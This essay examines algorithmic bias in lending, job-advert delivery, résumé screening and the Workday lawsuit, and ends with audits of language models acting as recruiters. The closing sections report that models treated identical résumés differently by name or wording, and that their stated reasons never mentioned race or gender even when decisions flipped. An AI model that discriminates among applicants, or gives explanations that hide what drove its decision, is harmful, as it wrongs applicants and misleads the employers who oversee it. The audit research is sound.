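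The hypothetical bank from earlier shows why this is misleading. It approved everyone with a default risk below 20%, regardless of group. In group A, it lent to 500 people with a 5% risk and 300 with a 15% risk, so 8.75% of its borrowers would default. In group B, it lent to 200 people with a 5% risk and 300 with a 15% risk, so 11% would default. The rates differ because group B's borrowers were closer to the limit on average, but someone who saw only these rates might conclude that the bank favoured group B. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

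A test based on profit, which goes back to Becker, largely avoids the problem. If the bank priced each loan to earn 8%, as in the formula above, it would charge riskier borrowers more and earn about 8% on both groups. If it earns more on one group than on another, it has charged the first group too much for its risk relative to the second. For example, a lender that puts a borrower's risk at 10% when it is really 13% will charge 20% and earn an average of only 4.4%. Under this test, a lender that earns equal profit across groups is not discriminating. The test assumes that lenders compete and care only about the average return, not its uncertainty.

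In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied this test to an American online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Software approved and priced the loans without human involvement. The researchers had data on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and all the information the lender's model used about each applicant. Because the law stops such lenders from recording race or gender, the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

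They measured profit by adding up each group's monthly payments and calculating the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which those payments are worth exactly the amount lent.

| Group | Share who defaulted | Average interest rate charged | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
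| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

By the profit test, the platform favoured Black borrowers and men. Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than White borrowers, but the higher rate did not make up for their higher losses. Women paid almost the same rate as men although they defaulted less often. Their loans returned 0.8 percentage points more than men's, which is about $75 a year on the average woman's loan of $9,418, and less as she pays it off.

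### Looking for the cause

To account for uncertainty, the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, which could have spoiled the test. If Black borrowers and men had been safer than others, the platform would have aimed to earn less from them. But Coots and colleagues found that its target returns for these two groups were among the highest, and that the share of money it lost on their loans was also among the highest. The platform's caution should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable than average.

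A more likely cause is that the platform misjudged risk. The platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information, without race or gender. Their model was accurate on average for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The platform's own prices followed the same pattern. Among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

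Adding race and gender to the researchers' model corrected these errors, just as adding race had corrected the diabetes scores described earlier. Overall accuracy barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have seen no reason to worry about how the model treated each group. The result fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models hardly help. Knowing race can correct a group's average prediction without making it much easier to tell which members of the group will repay.

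The researchers also considered whether the gaps arose because Black borrowers and men were better at finding good deals and turned down the platform's worse offers. Using 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gaps remained. This check is weaker than the others because only about 15% of approved applicants accepted an offer, so the researchers had to predict the returns on everyone else's loans from those of earlier borrowers.

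The COVID-19 pandemic is another possible explanation, and it is harder to exclude. Borrowers who took out three-year loans in 2019 were still repaying them during the pandemic. If it hurt Black borrowers' finances more than those of others with similar records, their loans would have earned less than expected even if the platform had judged their risk correctly in 2019. The researchers' model would show the same error, since they trained it on the same repayments. However, they cite other studies in which credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk or overestimated women's, which makes a one-off shock less likely to be the full explanation.

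The corrected model would have made Black applicants worse off in the short run, lowering their approval rate by about three percentage points and raising their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would have risen by about 1.5 points. Coots and colleagues present these figures only as an illustration, because American law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way. The law therefore blocks the most direct way to stop lenders overcharging women, even though the overcharging may itself be an unlawful disparate impact.

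### Whether accurate pricing is fair

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias measure how far a decision maker is from maximising profit. If an employer rejects one candidate and hires another of a different race who is expected to contribute less, swapping them would raise profit, so researchers call the decision biased. An employer that always picks the most profitable candidates passes this profit test, however unequal the result. Kasy calls this an "ideological sleight of hand", because it presents the interests of a company's owners as fairness to disadvantaged groups.

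In one of Kasy's examples, a company uses an algorithm to decide whom to promote. It passes over a Black woman because it predicts that she will have children, and a Black man because it predicts that he will have to care for older relatives. Both might then be less available outside normal hours. An economist who examines the system concludes that it does not discriminate, since it maximises profit as intended.

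Kasy would instead ask how decisions affect people's welfare, and give more weight to gains for those who are worse off. On this view, the three-point fall in Black applicants' approvals counts against the corrected lending model, and more accurate pricing is not enough to make up for it. But the conclusion would depend on what happened to the people affected, because a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. Kasy does not dismiss research on bias, since bias is one cause of unequal welfare and a possible place to intervene. Kasy also allows for a compromise that gives some weight to profit.

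Kasy proves that as a company's profit approaches what it would earn if it knew every outcome in advance, several well-known fairness measures come close to being satisfied and the conflicts between them disappear. The hypothetical bank makes an average of 67.5 per applicant, the most it can make with its information, and would make 159.5 if it knew exactly who would repay. By Kasy's formula, its profit would have to be within about 2 of that maximum to guarantee that its approval rates for reliable borrowers in the two groups differed by no more than five percentage points. At its actual profit, the formula guarantees nothing, and the rates are 86% and 60%. The proof therefore has little bearing on ordinary lenders, which can maximise profit on the information they have and still make very unequal errors across groups.

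The objection is stronger against the profit test itself. A lender that prices every loan accurately passes that test even if past discrimination in jobs or housing means one group pays far more and gets far fewer loans.

The reply is that credit law permits risk-based pricing. According to Coots and colleagues, as of December 2025 American courts had accepted only one business justification for a lending practice that leads to worse outcomes for a protected group, which is that the practice reflects creditworthiness. The profit test checks for price differences that creditworthiness cannot explain, so it measures whether a lender complies with this standard, but it cannot show whether the standard is just.

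The legal standard is also stricter than profit maximisation. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court rejected "market forces" as a justification for charging Black borrowers more than White ones. No court had yet applied that reasoning to pricing algorithms, though Coots and colleagues expect it to carry over. A lender that charges more to people who don't shop around maximises its profit but earns higher returns on their loans. If those people belong disproportionately to one group, the lender fails the test for equal returns. Equal returns are a sign of accurate pricing under competition, but a lender with captive customers can make more money when returns are unequal. Kasy describes such tests as measures of lost profit, which does not fit this case. His model leaves it out because it has a fixed wage and no price to set.

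The test misses more when a lender turns people away. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and still earn equal returns across groups. Thin credit files, which make scores less reliable, can have a similar effect without any intent to discriminate. A lender that correctly allows for unreliable scores could earn the same return on every group it lends to while turning away many people who would have repaid, and its profit figures would leave those people out.

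## Job adverts and screening models trained on past hiring

Like a lender, an employer can judge only the people who apply. Many applicants first hear of a job through an online advert that an automated system selected for them. If the system shows a vacancy to fewer women, fewer women are likely to apply, and even a fair screening model cannot pick women who never applied.

### Buying the cheapest clicks

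Social media companies sell advertising space by auction. Each time someone opens a page, the platform compares bids from advertisers who want to reach that person. It also predicts how likely the person is to respond to each advert, and one it rates as more relevant can beat a higher bid. An employer usually sets a budget or a top price per click and leaves the rest to the platform, which tries to get as many clicks as possible for the money.

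Suppose an employer will pay up to 20 cents a click for anyone who sees its job advert. Shops will pay 25 cents a click for half of the women using the site and a fifth of the men. The employer loses those auctions, so its advert reaches 50 of every 100 women and 80 of every 100 men. Women are less likely to see the advert because shops value their attention more, even though nobody in this example wanted to keep the job from them.

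Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this pattern in a field test on Facebook. They ran an advert in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths, and asked Facebook to show the advert to men and women over 18. They first bid up to 20 cents a click, and later up to 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where too few people had seen it.

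| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

In total, Facebook showed the advert to men about 28% more often than to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, at 45%.

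Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, which counts against the idea that Facebook had learned women weren't interested. Women also made up 54% of the site's American users and were more active than men, which suggests they weren't harder to find there. The gap was no larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling, which suggests Facebook hadn't picked up local prejudice about women's work. This last check is the weakest, because the researchers had figures on women's employment for only 80 of the 191 countries and counted the others as below the median.

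The price of advertising to women better explained why men saw the science careers advert more often. In separate data, advertisers paid more on average to reach women than men, and the premium was particularly high in the age group with the largest gap in who saw the advert. Women may cost more to reach because they are more likely to buy something after clicking on an advert, as they were in one online retailer's records. Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar campaigns on three other advertising platforms, and men saw the advert more often on all of them. Tucker told Scientific American, in *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that the same problem would affect adverts for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

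Women cost more to reach with job adverts, so an employer that cares only about cost has a reason to reach fewer of them. The financial penalty for prejudice that Becker described therefore does not protect women here.

In this test, the advert got almost as many clicks from women (3,507) as from men (3,570), because women who saw it were more likely to click. The researchers considered whether Facebook was deliberately balancing clicks between groups, but found no sign of it across age groups. Although the website got similar numbers of visits from women and men, a woman who would have been interested was still less likely than an interested man to find out that it existed.

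Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running a separate campaign for each sex, so that they could pay more to reach women. The platform automatically rejected this attempt because federal law does not allow job adverts aimed at only one sex. They also doubt that publishing the platform's code would have warned regulators, because regulators would have seen only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

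### Adverts that find their own audience

Price is only one of the causes. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts to separate the effects of the budget and the advert itself. When they ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. This is what we would expect from the auction example, where an employer that bids more than the shops has its adverts shown to women again.

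Content had a much larger effect. With the same target audience and bid, adverts about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and adverts for cosmetics one that was over 90% female. The picture alone could account for much of the difference. To find out whether users or the platform caused it, the researchers made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" squares differently. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and guessed who would like them.

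Ali and colleagues ran job adverts on Facebook, gave them all the same target audience and asked Facebook to optimise them for clicks. Their most skewed adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and 75% Black for taxi company adverts. The study covers only the researchers' own adverts, so it doesn't show how skewed the audiences for job adverts usually are.

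More men than women work in forestry, so Facebook could have been finding the people most likely to want the job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this explanation in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications at companies with different workforces. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more of them are women. Facebook's audience for each advert skewed in the same direction as the company's workforce. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so a platform can apparently sell job adverts without it.

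### What platforms and regulators changed

The first reforms restricted how advertisers could target users. Ali and colleagues note that Facebook settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop advertisers of jobs, housing or credit from targeting users by age, gender and certain kinds of location. This prevented those advertisers from openly excluding groups, but it could not have prevented the skew in Ali and colleagues' experiments, where the targeting was already neutral. The US housing department also sued Facebook in 2019, and the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated.

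Facebook's parent company, Meta, went further in a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, agreeing to build a "variance reduction system" for housing adverts, which it later extended to jobs and credit. The system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advert with those of everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that the system reduced the differences but made advertisers pay more to reach each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

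In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job adverts to Dutch users. The Institute's rulings are not binding.

### What a model learns from "was hired"

After people apply, a screening model ranks them, and what it learns depends on the outcome it is trained to predict. An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but it usually has only records of past applicants and which ones it hired.

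Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, but recruiters hired the best 20% of group A and only the best 10% of group B. A model trained on who was hired would rate people in group B as half as likely to be suitable. A model trained on who performed well would instead rate group B as better employees, because they had to meet a higher standard to be hired. If ability follows a bell curve, the people hired from group A are on average 1.40 standard deviations better than the typical applicant, and those from group B are 1.75 better. The second model would overrate group B, since its training data leaves out the people the recruiters turned down.

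Measures of performance can also be biased, because managers who rate their staff may share the recruiters' prejudices. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) gives the example of a model that counts long service as success, which penalises groups who leave sooner for reasons unrelated to how well they work. But a hiring decision is an especially poor thing to train a model to predict, because it records the recruiter's opinion of the applicant, not how the applicant later performed.

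### The London medical school

The program described earlier, which St George's Hospital Medical School in London used for its first round of screening, shows that a model can perform well at the wrong task. According to Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, the program's gradings agreed with the selectors' 90% to 95% of the time, so it succeeded at its target of matching them.

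Yet Lowry and Macpherson report that the program's bias against women and people with non-European names or birthplaces may have denied as many as 60 of the school's 2,500 applicants a year an interview. The journal concluded, as quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Investigators could read the program's rules, which gave it one advantage over the selectors.

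### Amazon's résumé tool

As Webster recounts, Amazon trained a model on ten years of its own résumé data. The model learned to penalise résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to mark down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned the project.

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's experimental recruiting tool comes from *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool That Showed Bias Against Women*, a Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin (2018) that relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. Most of the résumés used to train the models had come from men. By 2015 Amazon had noticed the bias, and its engineers edited the programs to ignore particular words that had put women at a disadvantage, but this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed"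 and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Deleting "women's" removes one clue to an applicant's sex but leaves many weaker ones, which are more revealing in combination. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, all equally able, and recruiters used to invite 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Five ordinary verbs each appear on half of the men's résumés and a quarter of the women's, independently of one another and of ability. About 25 men and probably no women will use all five verbs, while about 25 men and 47 women will use none.

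Recruiters invited nearly 20% of the people who used all five verbs but only about 13% of those who used none. A model trained on those invitations will learn to rank applicants who use the verbs higher. If the employer interviews the 25 applicants the model ranks highest, nearly all of them will be men, even though the model was never given names, sex or the word "women's". An engineer could delete these five verbs as well, but would then have to look for other words that reveal sex, and some of those words also describe real skills.

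If recruiters favoured men in the past, any information that helps a model predict who is a man will also help it predict whom they chose. The lasting fix is to train the model to predict something other than recruiters' choices, or to remove the preference for men from the training data.

### Models that did better than recruiters

A model trained on a company's past hiring does not always repeat the company's habits. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018) reports a field experiment at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. Cowgill trained a model on the company's past records, then randomly split the applicants it favoured into two groups. One group went straight to interview, while human screeners decided as usual whether to interview the other.

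The candidates the model sent to interview were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mainly from non-traditional candidates, such as people from less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous experience.

Cowgill's explanation is that human screeners are inconsistent, and a model can learn from the inconsistency. Suppose screeners interview half of the applicants from famous universities and, more or less on a whim, 5% of the rest. In the interviews, 20% of the first group and 30% of the second prove good enough for an offer. A model trained to predict who gets an interview will rate applicants from famous universities as ten times more likely to get one, while a model trained to predict who passes the interview will give higher scores to the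 other applicants, whom the screeners mostly overlooked. If the screeners had been consistent and never interviewed anyone from a lesser-known university, the records would not show how those applicants perform in interviews, and the model would have preserved the bias or made it worse.

Lambrecht and Tucker cite an earlier version of this work as a reason for optimism about algorithms, and offer their own results as a counterpoint. The two findings are compatible, since theirs concerns who hears about a job and this one concerns who gets an interview. "Non-traditional" also describes a candidate's background, so a company can interview more people from ordinary colleges without interviewing more women or more Black applicants.

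### A model that tries uncertain candidates

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) looked at race and sex directly in *Hiring as Exploration*. They used several years of applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, which rejected most people after reading their résumés. They built three models to choose whom to interview. Each predicted whether a candidate would be hired if interviewed. The first learned from the early applications and then stayed fixed. The second started the same way but was updated as new results came in. The third was also updated, but it added a bonus to a candidate's score when its prediction was uncertain.

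The bonus matters for people with unusual records. Suppose the model gives a candidate from a familiar background a 12% chance of being hired, give or take 1 point, and a candidate from a rare background a 10% chance, give or take 6. An ordinary model selects the first for interview. A model that adds the margin of error to the estimate scores them at 13 and 16, and selects the second. If people from that background do badly, their estimate falls and the margin shrinks, so the model stops selecting them. If they do well, the model has found good candidates whom the ordinary model would have kept passing over.

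All three models had a higher hiring yield (the share of interviewed candidates who get the job) than the company's recruiters. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 10% of the people the recruiters interviewed, 5% or less of those the two ordinary models chose, and nearly a quarter of those the exploring model chose. All three models chose a higher share of women than the recruiters had.

An employer that judged the ordinary models only by hiring yield would have been satisfied with them, even though they removed at least half of its Black and Hispanic interviewees. Updating the models with new results did not prevent this, because a model that rarely selects people from a group for interview gets few results about them. The exploring model improved hiring without this loss, so the loss was not necessary for better hiring.

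The results call for caution because the models' hiring yields are estimates. Nobody knows how most of the rejected applicants would have done. The researchers used several estimation methods, including one based on some screeners being more lenient than others, and the results agreed in direction. All three models were still trained to predict hiring decisions, so if interviewers were prejudiced, the models learned from those prejudiced decisions. The main version of the exploring model could also use race and sex as inputs, which might expose an American employer to a claim of disparate treatment.

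Vendors report good results too. Webster describes a study by Kassir and colleagues of 60 screening models that a commercial platform had built for 26 employers and trained with limits on group differences. Across about 400,000 candidates, Black applicants' selection rate was 93% of White applicants' on average, and women's was 98% of men's, both well above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers had ties to the platform, and an average across 60 models can hide a poor result in one of them. The models also had a fairness constraint, so the results are little evidence of how a system without one would behave.

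### Mobley v. Workday

These studies come from companies that gave researchers access. Applicants rejected by an ordinary employer have no such access. In February 2023 one of them, Derek Mobley, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications.

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a July 2024 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out Mobley's allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017, all without success. One was a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there on contract. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. He alleges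 that the tools rely on biased training data. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Columbus' BIN 1230, reports that the plaintiffs now say Workday trains the tools on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes.

An applicant can be rejected 100 times in a row without discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time, and the share would be far higher for competitive jobs. A rejection sent in the middle of the night, within an hour of the application, is better evidence that a machine made the decision, but it doesn't show why the machine rejected the applicant.

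Workday denies discriminating. It told Reuters that its tools consider only job qualifications and make no hiring decisions, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring. The claim that the tools consider only qualifications answers a charge of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, since Amazon's model disadvantaged women without being told anyone's sex.

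### What the court has decided

Judge Lin has so far mostly ruled on which claims may go ahead. At this stage a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it, as Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. In July 2024 she allowed the disparate-impact claims. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, who cannot escape the law by delegating hiring. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose and the theory that it was an employment agency.

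In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported. In July she refused to let the company appeal that ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 widened the case. She held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim by another plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, that the software can detect signs of illness such as medical leave. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable for screening its own job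 applicants, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them. The ruling did not affect Mobley's claim of racial disparate impact.

The plaintiffs have had less success in getting data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday could keep the results of its bias tests private. Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, so the results were privileged, even though the company tells the public that it runs such tests. Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' applicant records, which it did not control. But it had to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools itself.

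### Whether applicants can sue as a group

The size of the case now depends on whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that the same evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Two months later she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to also certify class actions covering race, sex, age and disability.

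Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group too. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. The company says the case concerns three features, which two companies built on different data and which each employer can switch on, switch off or adjust. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from nearly 500 employers that had not turned the features on as from 112 that had. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections.

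If Workday is right about the 500 employers, Mobley's experience could be typical of job hunting with or without AI. But these are one side's arguments, and comparing applicants' own accounts can't measure a difference in selection rates. That would require scores and outcomes for applicants of known age, race and sex, and employers hold most of that data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage any group.

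## Language models as recruiters and as agents with a performance target

Amazon trained its abandoned résumé tool on the company's own hiring records, so the tool learned patterns from that company's past hiring. An employer can instead use a general large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and then trains it in behaviours such as being helpful and avoiding offensive remarks. The employer usually plays no part in this training. It writes a prompt that describes the vacancy, the applicant and its goal, such as finding the best tenth of applicants or lowering labour costs.

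A model may discriminate because it has learned to associate certain names with certain jobs or salaries, which could affect its decisions whatever goal the employer sets. It may also discriminate because the employer's goal leads it to treat groups unequally when it otherwise would not. The goal causes the discrimination only in the second case, but most studies test the first.

### Identical résumés with different names

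The usual test is a paired-résumé audit, in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for signs of group identity, such as the name. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 American experiment, applicants with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A later study of 108 large companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points between applications to the same employer.

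In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A separate test of 13 of the models compared men and women in 48,048 pairs. The table shows seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points.

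| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 towards White names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 towards women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 towards Black names | 1.85 towards women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 towards Black names | 0.84 towards women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
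| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 towards Black names | 0.67 towards women |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured White names or men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant racial gap. Two of those nine results were weak enough to be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Of the 12 later models in the gender test, ten favoured women and two showed no significant gap.

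Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its gap means it rejected about 8% of White candidates and 10% of Black candidates. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25%. If that is the average of its rates for men and women, it accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. This is the only result in the study that would fall below the four-fifths threshold, and it disadvantages men.

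A model with no overall racial gap may still respond to names. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, choosing the White name 1,382 times and the Black name 1,421 times. Some of this may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently even on its least random setting. Particular names may also have affected its answers for reasons unrelated to race. Either way, an employer using it would interview some candidates and reject others who have the same record.

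Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past equal treatment and then back towards it. The results fit this account, but the study did not test it, and the comparison between generations depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also point out that a screener favouring either group treats applicants unequally.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes another audit in which models also rated women and people of colour above White men with identical qualifications. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage. Wherever they found a reliable difference between groups in hiring, White men's names scored lowest, but the differences were smaller than the ordinary variation between a model's answers to the same prompt. They limit this finding to the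 four models, three of which came from one company.

### More callbacks but lower pay

A different test seems to show the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 anonymous résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills identical. Each model read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

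All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On an $80,000 salary, that would be about $780 to $2,260 a year. Telling a model that it was an expert trained in fairness did not remove the gap.

But the male and female versions differed in more than gender. As well as a different name, title and pronouns, each had a few words of description based on stereotypes. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman "empathetic" and a "people manager". To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and also tried the male name with the female wording and the female name with the male wording. They tested four models, because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

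| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns on salary | Effect of the male wording on salary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

In the expert role, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary significantly only with Llama, while the male wording raised it with all four models, so the full gap of 0.98% to 2.82% is not due to gender alone. The effect of wording could still harm women if they describe themselves, or others describe them, in less forceful terms. The wording could also reflect a real difference in the work, since a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs.

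This explains most of the apparent conflict over GPT-4o-mini, which was in both studies. It favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points when only the name differed, and the higher salaries it gave men came from the wording. GPT-3.5 favoured men in both studies, so its results don't conflict.

For the other models, the result may depend on the question asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models whether to hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay, using 120 résumés on which only the name or pronouns changed. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended paying women less on average. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Because the researchers asked each question separately,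 the lower pay can't have been a response to the decision to hire.

One possible explanation is that training models how to behave works best on questions that look like a test of prejudice. A yes-or-no decision about someone with a distinctively Black name resembles such a test more than a request for a salary figure does. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that this training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place. They cite a study in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but gave lower-status jobs to people who wrote in African American English.

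They also argue that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models. Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from models. Their claim is too broad for hiring, where the newest OpenAI model in the audit by Gao and colleagues showed no significant gap by race or gender. Still, an employer that tests a model's interview decisions learns little about the salaries it would suggest.

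None of these audits gave the models a profit or cost objective, so the results show only what the models had already learned to associate with names and wording.

### Adding the details of a real job

An employer can tell the model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this works. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that such instructions brought racial and gender gaps close to zero when the prompt contained little besides a résumé and a request for a decision. They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

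The gaps in interview rates returned, reaching 12 percentage points, and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Adding details about Meta raised one Mistral model's racial gap from 2 points to 11. Deleting Meta's praise for diversity, which came from its careers page and might have explained the direction of the gaps, left the gap about as large in three commercial models.

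The effects of small changes to the prompt would have been hard to predict. The same three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

That last instruction is the closest these audits come to an employer's objective. As earlier examples showed, a strict cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in selection rates. But the paired résumés were identical, so any difference in scores came from the model, and the company details produced gaps even without a limit on places. The experiment therefore shows how easily a prompt can bring out a preference the model had already learned, but not that pursuing profit creates one.

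The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender and found none. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which one model changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and even in those cases the stated reasons were all about qualifications.

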